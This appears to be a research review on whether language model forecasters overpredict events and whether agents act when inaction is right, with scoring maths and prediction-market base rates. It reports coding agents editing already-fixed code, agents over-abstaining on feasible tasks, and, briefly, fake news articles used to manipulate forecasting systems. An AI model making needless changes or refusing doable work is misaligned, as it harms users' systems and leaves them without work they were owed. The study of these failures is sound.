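# Bias toward predicting that something happens in language model forecasts and agents

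## What counts as a non-event and as doing nothing

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate how likely future events are. Companies also use them to build agents, which act through tools, for instance by editing files, sending messages or paying invoices. In both uses, the right answer is often that nothing will happen or that nothing should be done. Researchers have asked whether models in either role are biased toward activity. A biased forecaster would assign too much probability to change, and a biased agent would act when it should have left things alone. Testing for this bias requires clear definitions of a non-event and of doing nothing.

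On 1 March, an editor asks a model whether a minister will resign by 30 June, and the model answers 20%. Separately, a software company's agent is told to deal with a bug report, but a programmer fixed the bug two weeks earlier and nobody closed the report. The 20% may be too high, but no single outcome can prove it, because even a perfect forecaster who gives 20% to many such resignations will see one in five occur. Any edit the agent makes to fix the bug is clearly unnecessary, because the code is already correct.

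### Yes, No and the status quo

The editor's question is binary and has a deadline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) notes that "Will X happen before date Y?" is a typical form on Metaculus, an online platform where people submit probability estimates. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of such a question, a condition and an expiry date. The condition has to be checkable. "Company X sees a net profit in the first quarter" meets this requirement, but people could disagree about whether the company "has a successful first quarter". The date is needed for the answer to be No, because without one the event could always still happen later.

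Resolving a question means recording its answer. If the question is whether a company will get a new chief executive by a given date, it resolves Yes on the day the company names one, but it normally can't resolve No until the deadline. Written criteria specify "how and when a question will resolve", in the words of Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Some questions still end ambiguously, and Spiro excluded those from his data.

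A non-event means that the named change does not occur by the deadline. The status quo outcome is whatever will be true at the deadline if nothing relevant changes. For "Will the minister resign by 30 June?", both give the answer No. If the question is instead "Will the minister still be in office on 30 June?", the status quo answer is Yes. A non-event can also occur when the status quo has ended. If the prime minister dismisses the minister in May, the resignation question still resolves No, even though the minister has left office. Some questions, such as which of two teams will win a cup final, have no status quo answer.

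A model might therefore lean toward Yes, whatever Yes means, or toward change. Only the second is event bias, which means giving too much probability to change over the status quo, however the question is worded. Asking each question both ways helps to separate the two. Pratt and colleagues rewrote each event as its opposite, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. If a model gives 30% to "the minister will leave office" and 85% to "the minister will stay", the sum is 1.15, so the model leans toward Yes in at least one wording. If it instead gives 30% and 70%, but only 10% of ministers in this position leave, its answers are consistent and it still has an event bias, which you could detect only by comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

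### Measuring forecasts against outcomes

Write pᵢ for the probability a model gives to Yes on question i, oᵢ for the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) and N for the number of questions. The base rate is the share of cases in a stated class in which the event occurs:

base rate = (1/N) Σ oᵢ

The choice of reference class matters as much as the arithmetic. If 24 of 200 comparable ministers resigned within a year, the base rate for a one-year question is 12%. For a question with four months left, it is about 4% if resignations are spread evenly over the year. A narrower class, such as ministers under investigation for fraud, would give a different rate, based on fewer cases.

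Base rates are a starting point for forecasts and a benchmark for scoring them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to look first for similar past events and their frequency. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compare each model with a constant forecast that gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions in the set that resolved Yes. That forecast ignores the content of the questions, so a model that cannot beat it has added little. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because the share of Yes answers is known only after the questions resolve.

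Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin k with the share of events there:

calibration gap in bin k = (average forecast in k) − (share of events in k)

Given enough questions, every gap is close to zero for a calibrated forecaster. For example, about 20% of the events given a probability of about 20% occur. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A forecaster who answers every question with the correct base rate is calibrated, but those forecasts do not distinguish a minister who is likely to lose office from one who is secure.

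The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a simple rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster put on the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% expects 0.58 points for reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating raises their expected score.

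The signed error keeps the direction that the Brier score throws away:

signed error on question i = pᵢ − oᵢ

mean signed error = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ) = average forecast − base rate

Spiro calls the mean "directional bias". A positive value means that forecasts of Yes run too high.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, three of the events occur, and its average forecast is 0.42. The base rate is 0.30, so the mean signed error is 0.42 − 0.30 = +0.12. If the model forecasts 0.42 every time, each of the seven non-events contributes an error of +0.42 and each of the three events contributes −0.58. These errors add up to 1.20, or 0.12 per question, and the Brier score is (7 × 0.42² + 3 × 0.58²) / 10 = 0.2244.

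Suppose a second model gives 0.18 to all ten questions. Its mean signed error is −0.12, so it understates the probability of events by as much as the first model overstates it. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.18² + 3 × 0.82²) / 10 = 0.2244, the same as the first model's. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so nobody could tell from the Brier scores which model overpredicts events.

Splitting up the Brier score does not bring the sign back. Li and colleagues use a standard decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

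Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how much the share of events in each bin differs from the overall base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. Both models in the example have an uncertainty of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, a resolution of zero (they never distinguish one question from another) and a reliability of 0.12² = 0.0144. The decomposition shows that both models are miscalibrated, but not whether their forecasts are too high or too low.

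The mean signed error can miss hedging, the habit of pulling forecasts toward 50%. Suppose one event occurs in a first group of ten questions and nine occur in a second, and a model forecasts 30% for every question in the first group and 70% for every question in the second. Its forecasts are 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, so the mean error is zero. A nonzero mean error can also arise by chance. If 0.42 had been the right probability for each of the ten questions in the earlier example, and the events were independent, the number of events would vary around 4.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so three events would not be unusual. The same error of +0.12 over a thousand independent questions would be very hard to attribute to chance.

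The signed error also depends on how questions are worded, because it measures a lean toward Yes. To measure event bias, an analyst has to recode the questions in which Yes means the status quo, replacing the forecast p with 1 − p and the outcome o with 1 − o. This reverses the sign of the error and doesn't change the Brier score. Without recoding, if a model assigned change 0.12 too much probability in every question, and Yes meant change in half of them and the status quo in the other half, the errors would cancel and the mean signed error would be zero.

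### Three reasons for an agent to hold back

For an agent, doing nothing, or abstaining, usually means withholding a particular action while still doing other work. The agent with the stale bug report should read the code, try to reproduce the bug and tell the user that somebody has already fixed it, but it should not change the code. An agent can have three quite different reasons to abstain.

A bug report requires no action if the bug has already been fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such reports in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* and found that the agents often edit the code anyway. The researchers took real bug reports from open-source projects, applied the fixes the projects had accepted, and gave an agent each report along with the repaired code. Ideally, the code works exactly as it did before the agent started.

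In other cases the user does want something done, but the request is unclear or risky. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to send "the patient's record" to an email address, with no patient named. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. The risk may be clear from the request, as when a user asks the agent to post their own salary details to the company's chat channel, or it may appear only during the work, as when files in a temporary folder turn out to be tagged "do not delete". *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the missing preconditions into gaps of specification, verification and authority. "Give Sarah a bonus" lacks specification because it leaves open which Sarah, how much and why. An agent that cannot tell whether its last payment went through lacks verification, and should run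 one limited check before continuing. An agent about to make a binding commitment that the user has not approved lacks authority. In all these cases the agent holds back only to ask or check, and often acts afterward.

Finally, the task may be impossible. The user may want a message sent on Slack when the agent has only email tools, a necessary tool may return an error every time, or the instructions may contradict each other. The agent should then report the obstacle. Liu and colleagues still count a task as possible if the agent can complete it another way. For example, if the tool for forwarding email is broken but the agent can read the message and send it as a new email, it should do so. Stopping instead would be over-abstention, which means withholding a needed action.

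The tests cover different reasons for doing nothing. None of the eight scenarios in *AgentAbstain* is a plain case of nothing needing to be done, while the main test by Gloaguen and colleagues contains only such cases, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. The tests also define abstention differently. Gloaguen and colleagues count an agent as abstaining if it leaves executable code unchanged, even if it adds tests or comments, and it need not explain itself. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues require the agent to end with an explicit refusal or a question and to have taken none of the critical actions, which are the state-changing steps that would carry out the request. An agent that changes nothing and stops without refusing or asking a question would therefore pass the coding test but fail *AgentAbstain*.

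### Belief error and choice error

An agent that edits the repaired code may think the bug is still there. Or it may have established that the bug is gone and edited the code all the same. The outcome is identical, but the agent has made a belief error in the former case and a choice error in the latter. When nothing needs doing, four combinations are possible:

| The agent's belief | What it does | Diagnosis |
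|---|---|---|
| No need to act | Holds back | Correct |
| No need to act | Acts | Choice error |
| Need to act | Acts | Belief error |
| Need to act | Holds back | Belief error, masked by a choice error |

A probability forecast involves no further action, so event bias in forecasts is a belief error. Action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better, can come from a belief error or a choice error. The closest term in the literature for a choice error is the "knowing-doing gap", which *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes as having the knowledge a task requires but failing to act on it.

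To identify a belief error, researchers need evidence that the agent misjudged the situation even though it had, or could easily have obtained, the information to judge it correctly. For a choice error, they need evidence that the agent judged the situation correctly and then took the wrong action. Both require a record of the agent's beliefs that is separate from its actions. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, searched the logs of coding agents for explicit acknowledgement that the bug was already fixed. An acknowledgement before an unnecessary edit is evidence of a choice error. The lack of one is weaker evidence of a belief error, because an agent can notice that the bug is fixed without writing it down.

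*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) requires an agent to write down what it thinks is going on each time it acts. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and submits a written account with each weekly order. Deb and Krishnan grade these accounts separately from the costs. They also compare the agent with a reference policy that receives the same weekly observations, so a difference in observations cannot explain a shortfall, although the policy also knows the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, which the agent has only in outline. The written accounts are still stated beliefs, which may differ from what drives the model's choices.

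Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, distinguish whether a model needs a tool such as a calculator (need), whether it internally registers that need (belief), and whether it calls the tool (action). They had the model answer each question ten times unaided and counted the tool as necessary if it failed even once. To measure belief, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. A mismatch between need and belief is a belief error, and a mismatch between belief and action is a choice error. The weakness of this method is that they trained the classifier to predict need itself, so it can show that the activations contain information about need, but not that the model has a belief about it.

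An action can be right even when it is probably unnecessary. If restarting a server costs €1 and prevents an outage that would cost €20, restarting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an outage is above 5%. An agent that puts the chance at 10% and restarts the server has made no choice error, even if the outage would never have come. If the true chance was 1%, the agent made a belief error. To establish a choice error in such a case, a researcher needs to know the agent's own probability and what acting and not acting would each cost.

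## Why most forecasting questions resolve No

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts on future events. Traders buy Yes or No contracts on whether an event will happen, and each contract pays $1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. Of all resolved markets, 73.3% resolved No and 26.7% resolved Yes, according to Polymarket's accuracy page, as reported in Protos' article *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*.

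Most questions in other collections also resolve No, but the share varies widely. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical Yes share on Metaculus at about 30%. They also had language models write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, and got almost the same share. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built a benchmark that takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the Yes share for 200 of these.

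| Question set | Questions | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Nel's full set | 1,531 | 42.3% |
| Metaculus, historical | not stated | about 30% |
| Machine-written, Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | 29.1% |
| Polymarket, all resolved markets | not stated | 26.7% |
| ForecastBench, market questions | 200 | 12% |

The 73.3% is the share of questions that resolved No, which may differ a good deal from the share in which the status quo survived. If ten people run for president and each has a separate question, nine of the questions resolve No even if the country elects a new president.

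### What makes No the common answer

Deadlines are one cause. Suppose an event that has not yet happened has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. Its chance of happening within t months is

1 − 0.97ᵗ

which comes to 3% for one month, 17% for six months, 31% for a year and 52% for two years. A question writer who picks a short deadline gets a No most of the time, and one who picks a long deadline can get a Yes more often than not, about the same event. The effect runs the other way when Yes means the status quo.

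Specific conditions also reduce the number of outcomes that count as Yes. A typical question template in ForecastBench asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value. The question resolves No if the number rises by only 6% or falls. Combining conditions lowers the chance of Yes further. Two independent events with a 30% chance each have a 9% chance of both occurring. Karger and colleagues also pair up questions and ask for the probability of all four combinations (both happen, only the first, only the second, neither). Exactly one of the four must occur, so a quarter of these forecasts resolve Yes.

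Separate questions about rival candidates also lower the share that resolve Yes, because only one candidate can win. Polymarket groups related markets under one event, so "Presidential Election Winner 2024" contained separate markets for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted 614,883 markets with at least one trade, in 255,427 events. Events averaged 2.4 markets overall, 5.0 in sports and 7.75 in weather, and one sports event had 144. If only one of seven markets can resolve Yes, the Yes share cannot exceed about 14%. This effect is limited because at least half of the events had a single market, and some of the larger ones group questions that can all resolve Yes.

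Question writers probably also prefer dramatic possibilities. Polymarket has taken bets on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, an American acquisition of Greenland and a bitcoin price of $1 million, and few people would trade on ordinary events. The evidence for this cause is indirect. No human individually chose the subjects of the machine-written questions, yet 29.1% of them resolved Yes, close to the rate for human-written questions on Metaculus. Either the format accounts for most of the No resolutions, or the models have picked up the habits of human question writers and of the journalists whose articles they started from.

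### One platform, several base rates

The share of questions that resolve Yes varies widely by topic. Among the 300 Kalshi questions Nel used for testing, the share was 20.8% for elections, 34.9% for sports, 52.7% for politics and 60.0% for companies. The groups are small (24 election questions, 30 about companies), so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap of almost 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. The share also depends on how researchers handle related questions. Nel kept at most two from any recurring series. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a benchmark called Prophet Arena, keeps every market in an event but weights each by one divided by the number of markets in that event, so that large events don't dominate the score. For example, a dataset might contain an election with ten candidates, each with their own market, and one separate question that resolves Yes.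 The Yes share is then 2 in 11, or 18%, if each market counts equally, but 55% (the average of 10% and 100%) if each event does.

The share of questions that resolve Yes can also change over time. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michal Dubrawski quotes a July message from Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre about the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. By Aguirre's rough count, 54% of binary questions on Metaculus had resolved Yes since 1 March, and 62% of those on its pandemic site, compared with a historical average of about 30%. He called it "a meta trend that things are happening". Forecasts based on the historical rate that spring would have been much too low.

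The share of the same questions that resolve Yes also depends on when they are sampled. The event with a 3% monthly chance and a one-year deadline has a 31% chance on the day the question opens, but only a 6% chance if the question is still open with two months to go. Karger and colleagues remove resolved questions from ForecastBench's question bank every night and draw only from the open ones. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark, that half of its market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Drawing only from open questions probably explains much of the difference between Polymarket's overall 26.7% and the 11% for Polymarket questions in the ForecastBench sample, though the benchmark's preference for heavily traded markets may also contribute.

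Collecting resolved questions too soon has the opposite effect, because questions that resolve before their deadline normally resolve Yes. Suppose 100 questions open in January with a December deadline, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. At the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all Yes. The distortion is much smaller on a platform with both old and new questions. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured it on Metaculus, where including questions whose scheduled resolution date had not yet arrived raised the frequency of Yes by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecast probabilities. An analyst who overlooked this would underestimate forecasters' tendency to overpredict events.

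Some classes of question usually resolve Yes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examines whether company mergers will go through, and about 84% of them do. Completing a merger changes the status quo, but the companies have already agreed to it and are working toward it. A model that had learned "most things don't happen" from Polymarket and applied it to mergers would do very badly. Base rates differ between question sets, so a forecaster has to find out which set a question came from before using one.

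### Scores for forecasts that ignore the question

A skewed set makes uninformed forecasts look good. With 26.7% of questions resolving Yes, someone who answers 0% every time has an error of 1 on the Yes questions and 0 on the rest:

0.267 × 1² + 0.733 × 0² = 0.267

A constant forecast of 26.7% does better:

0.267 × 0.733² + 0.733 × 0.267² = 0.196

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. When 73.3% of questions resolve No, always answering 0% scores 0.267, which is slightly worse even though it favors the correct outcome on most questions. Always answering 0% scores better than always answering 50% only when fewer than 25% of questions resolve Yes. On a set like the ForecastBench sample, where 12% resolve Yes, always answering 0% scores 0.12 and always answering 12% scores 0.106, so a model could get a good Brier score there without knowing anything about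 the individual questions.

The weighted Brier score, which Pratt and colleagues introduced in their study of an internal prediction market at Google, takes away this advantage. It averages the squared errors separately for Yes and No questions and then gives the two averages equal weight:

weighted Brier score = ½ × [average of (1 − p)² over Yes questions] + ½ × [average of p² over No questions]

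| Same forecast for every question | Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.267 | 0.50 |
| 26.7% | 0.196 | 0.304 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the weighted score, the best constant forecast is 50% whatever the base rate, which is useful when the rare outcome matters most. The merger study reports both the weighted and ordinary scores because a forecaster who always predicted completion would get an ordinary score of about 0.16 and miss every failed deal.

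The weighting can reward event bias by giving better scores to forecasts that inflate small probabilities. At a 26.7% Yes rate, each Yes question counts 2.7 times as much as each No question, so the score is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance gets the best expected weighted score by reporting 23%. A model can therefore look better on the weighted score than on the ordinary one just because its forecasts are too high.

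### Models against the base rate

Li and colleagues compared four of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models with a constant forecast on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, a benchmark they call Resolved Market Forecasting. Each model saw only the question, with no news and no market price. To limit how much the models could rely on remembered outcomes, the main results use about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still have seen some of those outcomes, because its training data run to January 2026, but it did no better than the others.

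The constant forecast scored 0.216 on these questions. A constant forecast at base rate b scores b × (1 − b), so about 32% of the questions resolved Yes, a little above Polymarket's overall figure. The Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better than the constant. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, statistically indistinguishable from the constant, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which is worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

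Scores varied more between topics than between Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. The lower geopolitics score does not establish that it understands geopolitics better, because there were only 34 geopolitics questions, and a constant forecast would also have scored about 0.10 if one in nine of them had resolved Yes.

Models beat the constant by more in a study by Bosse and colleagues, which gave them the results of web research before asking for a forecast. A constant forecast at the base rate would score 0.207, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, improvements of 35% and 28%. The questions differ from those in the Polymarket study, so research may not account for all of the difference, but the Claude models' narrow margin is evidence only about 2025 models working from memory.

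Nel reports a much worse result on 300 Kalshi questions, 40% of which resolved Yes. Always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.24. Of the five models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, at 0.227, while the others scored between 0.339 and 0.433. GPT-5.2 came last at 0.433, worse than the 0.40 it would have scored by answering 0% every time.

Those four scores are open to doubt. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. If it meant these numbers as probabilities of Yes, it was predicting Yes almost every time and was right on about 41% of questions. But its yes-or-no answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that "no", which the scoring treated as a high probability of Yes. DeepSeek-V3.2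 has a similar mismatch, with 46% against 64.3%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the two figures nearly agree, so its narrow win over the constant is the most reliable result in the study.

### The bot that always bets No

Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, wrote a trading program called Nothing Ever Happens that buys only No contracts, on the idea that this might be profitable if nearly three in four markets resolve No. He released the code in April 2026 and told his followers not to expect profits. Protos describes the bot as losing money but gives no figure for the loss, and the account in Crispin's screenshot held only $2,859, so the bot's record is weaker evidence about the strategy than the arithmetic is.

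A No contract that costs c and pays $1 with probability q earns q − c on average. At a price of 75 cents, a trader who wins 73.3% of the time loses 1.7 cents per contract. Crispin, who wrote that the bot had to buy below 73 cents in the long run, set a ceiling of 65 cents. At 65 cents, the same calculation gives a profit of 8.3 cents, but the 73.3% is the rate for all markets. It does not apply here because No is cheap only in markets where traders see a good chance of Yes.

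Suppose No costs 90 cents in half of all markets and 56.6 cents in the other half, and each price matches the true probability of No. Overall, 73.3% of markets resolve No. A bot that pays at most 65 cents for No buys only in the second half, wins 56.6% of the time, and breaks even before fees. To make money, it would have to find markets where traders overestimate the chance of the event, and the overall No rate doesn't help it find them.

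Market prices are also hard to beat, even with more effort. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entrants, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because the price in their question materials was ten days older than the one they were measured against.

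Polymarket also lists "Nothing Ever Happens" markets, which bundle several unlikely events and pay out if none of them occurs. Traders gave "nothing" only a 56% chance in the 2026 annual edition. That is consistent with a low chance for each event. For example, if ten independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that none happens is about 60%. "Nothing" lost in two earlier bundles, one about Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and one about American military strikes, because at least one of the listed events occurred.

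### Are unlikely outcomes too expensive?

The bot could still profit if traders consistently paid too much for unlikely events. Economists have long observed a similar pattern at racetracks, called the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on longshots lose more per dollar than bets on favorites. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until the market resolved.

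| How the returns are averaged | Contracts below 10 cents | Contracts at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| By dollar spent | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Each market equally | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Each event equally | +4.09% | +0.39% |

The first two rows show the pattern familiar from racetracks, although the 19% loss is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −47% to +8%). In the last row, the loss on longshots becomes a gain because events with many markets tend to have worse longshot returns, and those events count many times over when each market has equal weight. In both main calculations, longshots lost money in politics and crypto and made money in sports, though the sports gains could be due to chance.

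Longshots are mispriced by very little in terms of probability. The average contract below 10 cents cost 1.17 cents and paid out 0.94% of the time. That error of 0.23 percentage points is a large percentage loss only because the price is so low. Errors were larger in the middle of the price range. With each market weighted equally, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. The prices at which Crispin's bot buys overlap with this middle range. But the figures combine Yes and No contracts, and a cheap contract can be a bet on No, such as one at 8 cents that Trump would lose, so they cannot show whether No was underpriced or whether traders overrated change.

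It is also unclear why people buy longshots at a loss. They may misjudge the odds, or they may know the odds and enjoy the chance of a big win. If habitual gamblers were behind the losses, they should lose a larger percentage of their longshot spending than other buyers do. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22% on them, only slightly more than the 20% everyone else lost. Simple misjudgment of small probabilities also fits poorly, because it should produce the largest errors at the extremes, where Polymarket's errors were smallest.

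## Do models put too much probability on events?

On Metaculus questions, language models from 2023 to 2025 overestimated the probability of Yes by about 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Much less is known about the direction of errors in models from late 2025 and 2026, because most benchmarks publish only measures such as the Brier score, which don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

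### An early lean toward Yes

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) gives an early sign that models put too much probability on events. It tested twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 31 binary questions from a tournament that Metaculus ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Three of the models could search the web. The researchers asked each model each question three times, starting within 48 hours of the question opening, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The 1,007 forecasts averaged 57.35%, with a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes, so the mean signed error was about +0.12.

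Schoenegger and colleagues called this an acquiescence effect, after survey respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. They did not ask the questions in reverse, so the models may instead have overestimated the chance of change.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the average forecast was significantly above 50%, with a t-statistic of 86.20, but that is roughly what a test against zero would give. A test against 50% gives about 11 from the same figures. Neither test shows that the forecasts were too high, because they should be compared with the share of questions that resolved Yes, and because the 1,007 forecasts cover only 31 questions and so are not independent. If the average forecast had been right, about 18 questions would have resolved Yes, with a standard deviation of up to 2.8, so the actual count of 14 is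 within the range expected by chance.

Spiro's results are much less likely to be due to luck. He used 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question, but no news, and asked for a single number with no written reasoning. The mean signed error was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. The published Brier scores imply a standard error of about 0.017 for each figure, so all three are about four to eight standard errors above zero. When a model answered about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. Spiro does not state what share of the questions resolved Yes.

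The agreement between the three models adds less support than it seems to. Their errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they behave like "a single oracle with noise". But all three errors on a question include the same outcome, which raises the correlation however different the forecasts are. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick numbers independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on a set where 30% of questions resolve Yes. Their errors would have a correlation of

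(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2²) = 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84

The correlation also says nothing about direction, because it would be the same if every forecast were ten points lower.

### Leaked outcomes and unlucky questions

Spiro collected his forecasts in 2025, so the models could have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Such leaks can raise accuracy substantially. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right outcome on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but on only 44% of those that resolved later.

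To check for leaks, Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Removing them left 414 questions. He reports Brier scores and correlations for this smaller set, but signed errors only for the full set.

The missing signed errors can be estimated by dividing the total by 414 instead of 568, because errors on flagged questions lie between −0.05 and +0.05 by definition and so add little to the total. This raises the mean errors to about +0.16 for GPT-4o, +0.10 for Claude and +0.19 for Gemini. These estimates are rough, because the paper's Brier scores for the two sets do not quite fit its definition of a leak. They are probably also too high, because the filter discards easy questions that the models forecast well without any leak.

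Spiro argues that leaks make models more accurate, so his estimates of bias are conservative. That is true only if models remember non-events as well as they remember events. Newspapers report that a minister has resigned, but they rarely report that a minister did not resign this month. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of 100 questions, and 30 of them resolve Yes, so that its mean signed error is zero. If it remembers 15 of the events from training and answers 100% for those, its average forecast becomes

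(15 × 1 + 85 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.405

and its mean signed error rises to +0.105, although nothing is wrong with its forecasts of events it does not remember. Leaks of this kind could account for much of the error Spiro found, and his filter would miss any outcome that only one or two of the models remembered. They cannot explain the error in the 2023 tournament, where the events were still in the future.

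The questions themselves may also have been unusual. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of the Metaculus crowd in five topics, such as technology and health. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the errors had a correlation of 0.87, and he concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to establish this (the p-value is 0.053). In technology, the models and the crowd both had errors of about +0.25, but the crowd's figure comes from only 16 questions. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant in Spiro's own test. The similar errors could also come from the outcomes, since everyone's forecasts for technology would look too high if unusually few technology events happened in those years.

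The crowd's error, weighted by the number of questions in each topic, averaged about +0.07 in the earlier period, close to Claude's error on the full set. Yet the crowd was far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set, against 0.161 for Claude. Either skilled human forecasters also overpredicted events, or an unusually large number of these questions happened to resolve No. If the second is true, part of the models' error comes from the choice of questions.

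### How news changes the forecasts

Spiro's models answered from memory, but many forecasting systems now search for news first. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied how fake articles can manipulate such systems, and they first measured performance with genuine news. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes 3 8B, on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved Yes. The system searched an archive of 17.4 million articles and retrieved only those archived before the forecast date.

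Giving the models news articles made their overprediction worse. Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% without news to 49% with it, and Hermes's rose from 42% to 48%. News also helped the models tell events from non-events. For Hermes, the chance that a random event received a higher forecast than a random non-event rose from 72% to 75%. But the forecasts rose so much overall that the Brier scores got worse, from 0.159 to 0.250 for Qwen. Forecasting 15% for every question would have scored 0.127. In a third setup, Qwen received fewer articles and a prompt that stressed base rates, and its average forecast was 39%, still far too high.

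Both Spiro and Lu and Zhang also report the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute calibration gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Comparing it with the signed error shows whether the forecasts were too high throughout the range or only in part of it.

| Study and model | News | Mean signed error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, GPT-4o | No | +0.118 | 0.115 |
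| Spiro, Claude Sonnet | No | +0.071 | 0.079 |
| Spiro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | +0.140 | 0.149 |
| Lu and Zhang, Qwen | No | +0.18 | 0.183 |
| Lu and Zhang, Qwen | Yes | +0.34 | 0.343 |
| Lu and Zhang, Qwen with base-rate prompt | Yes | +0.24 | 0.242 |
| Lu and Zhang, Hermes | No | +0.27 | 0.270 |
| Lu and Zhang, Hermes | Yes | +0.33 | 0.325 |

The calibration error and signed error columns nearly match in every row, so almost all of the miscalibration was in one direction. Hedging would normally make the calibration error clearly larger than the signed error, but it could produce the same match in a model that rarely gave high forecasts.

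Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes are much weaker than the leading models, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how the leading models behave. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models, most of them stronger, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. For each question, each model read summaries of about 30 news articles and made five forecasts, which Lu combined.

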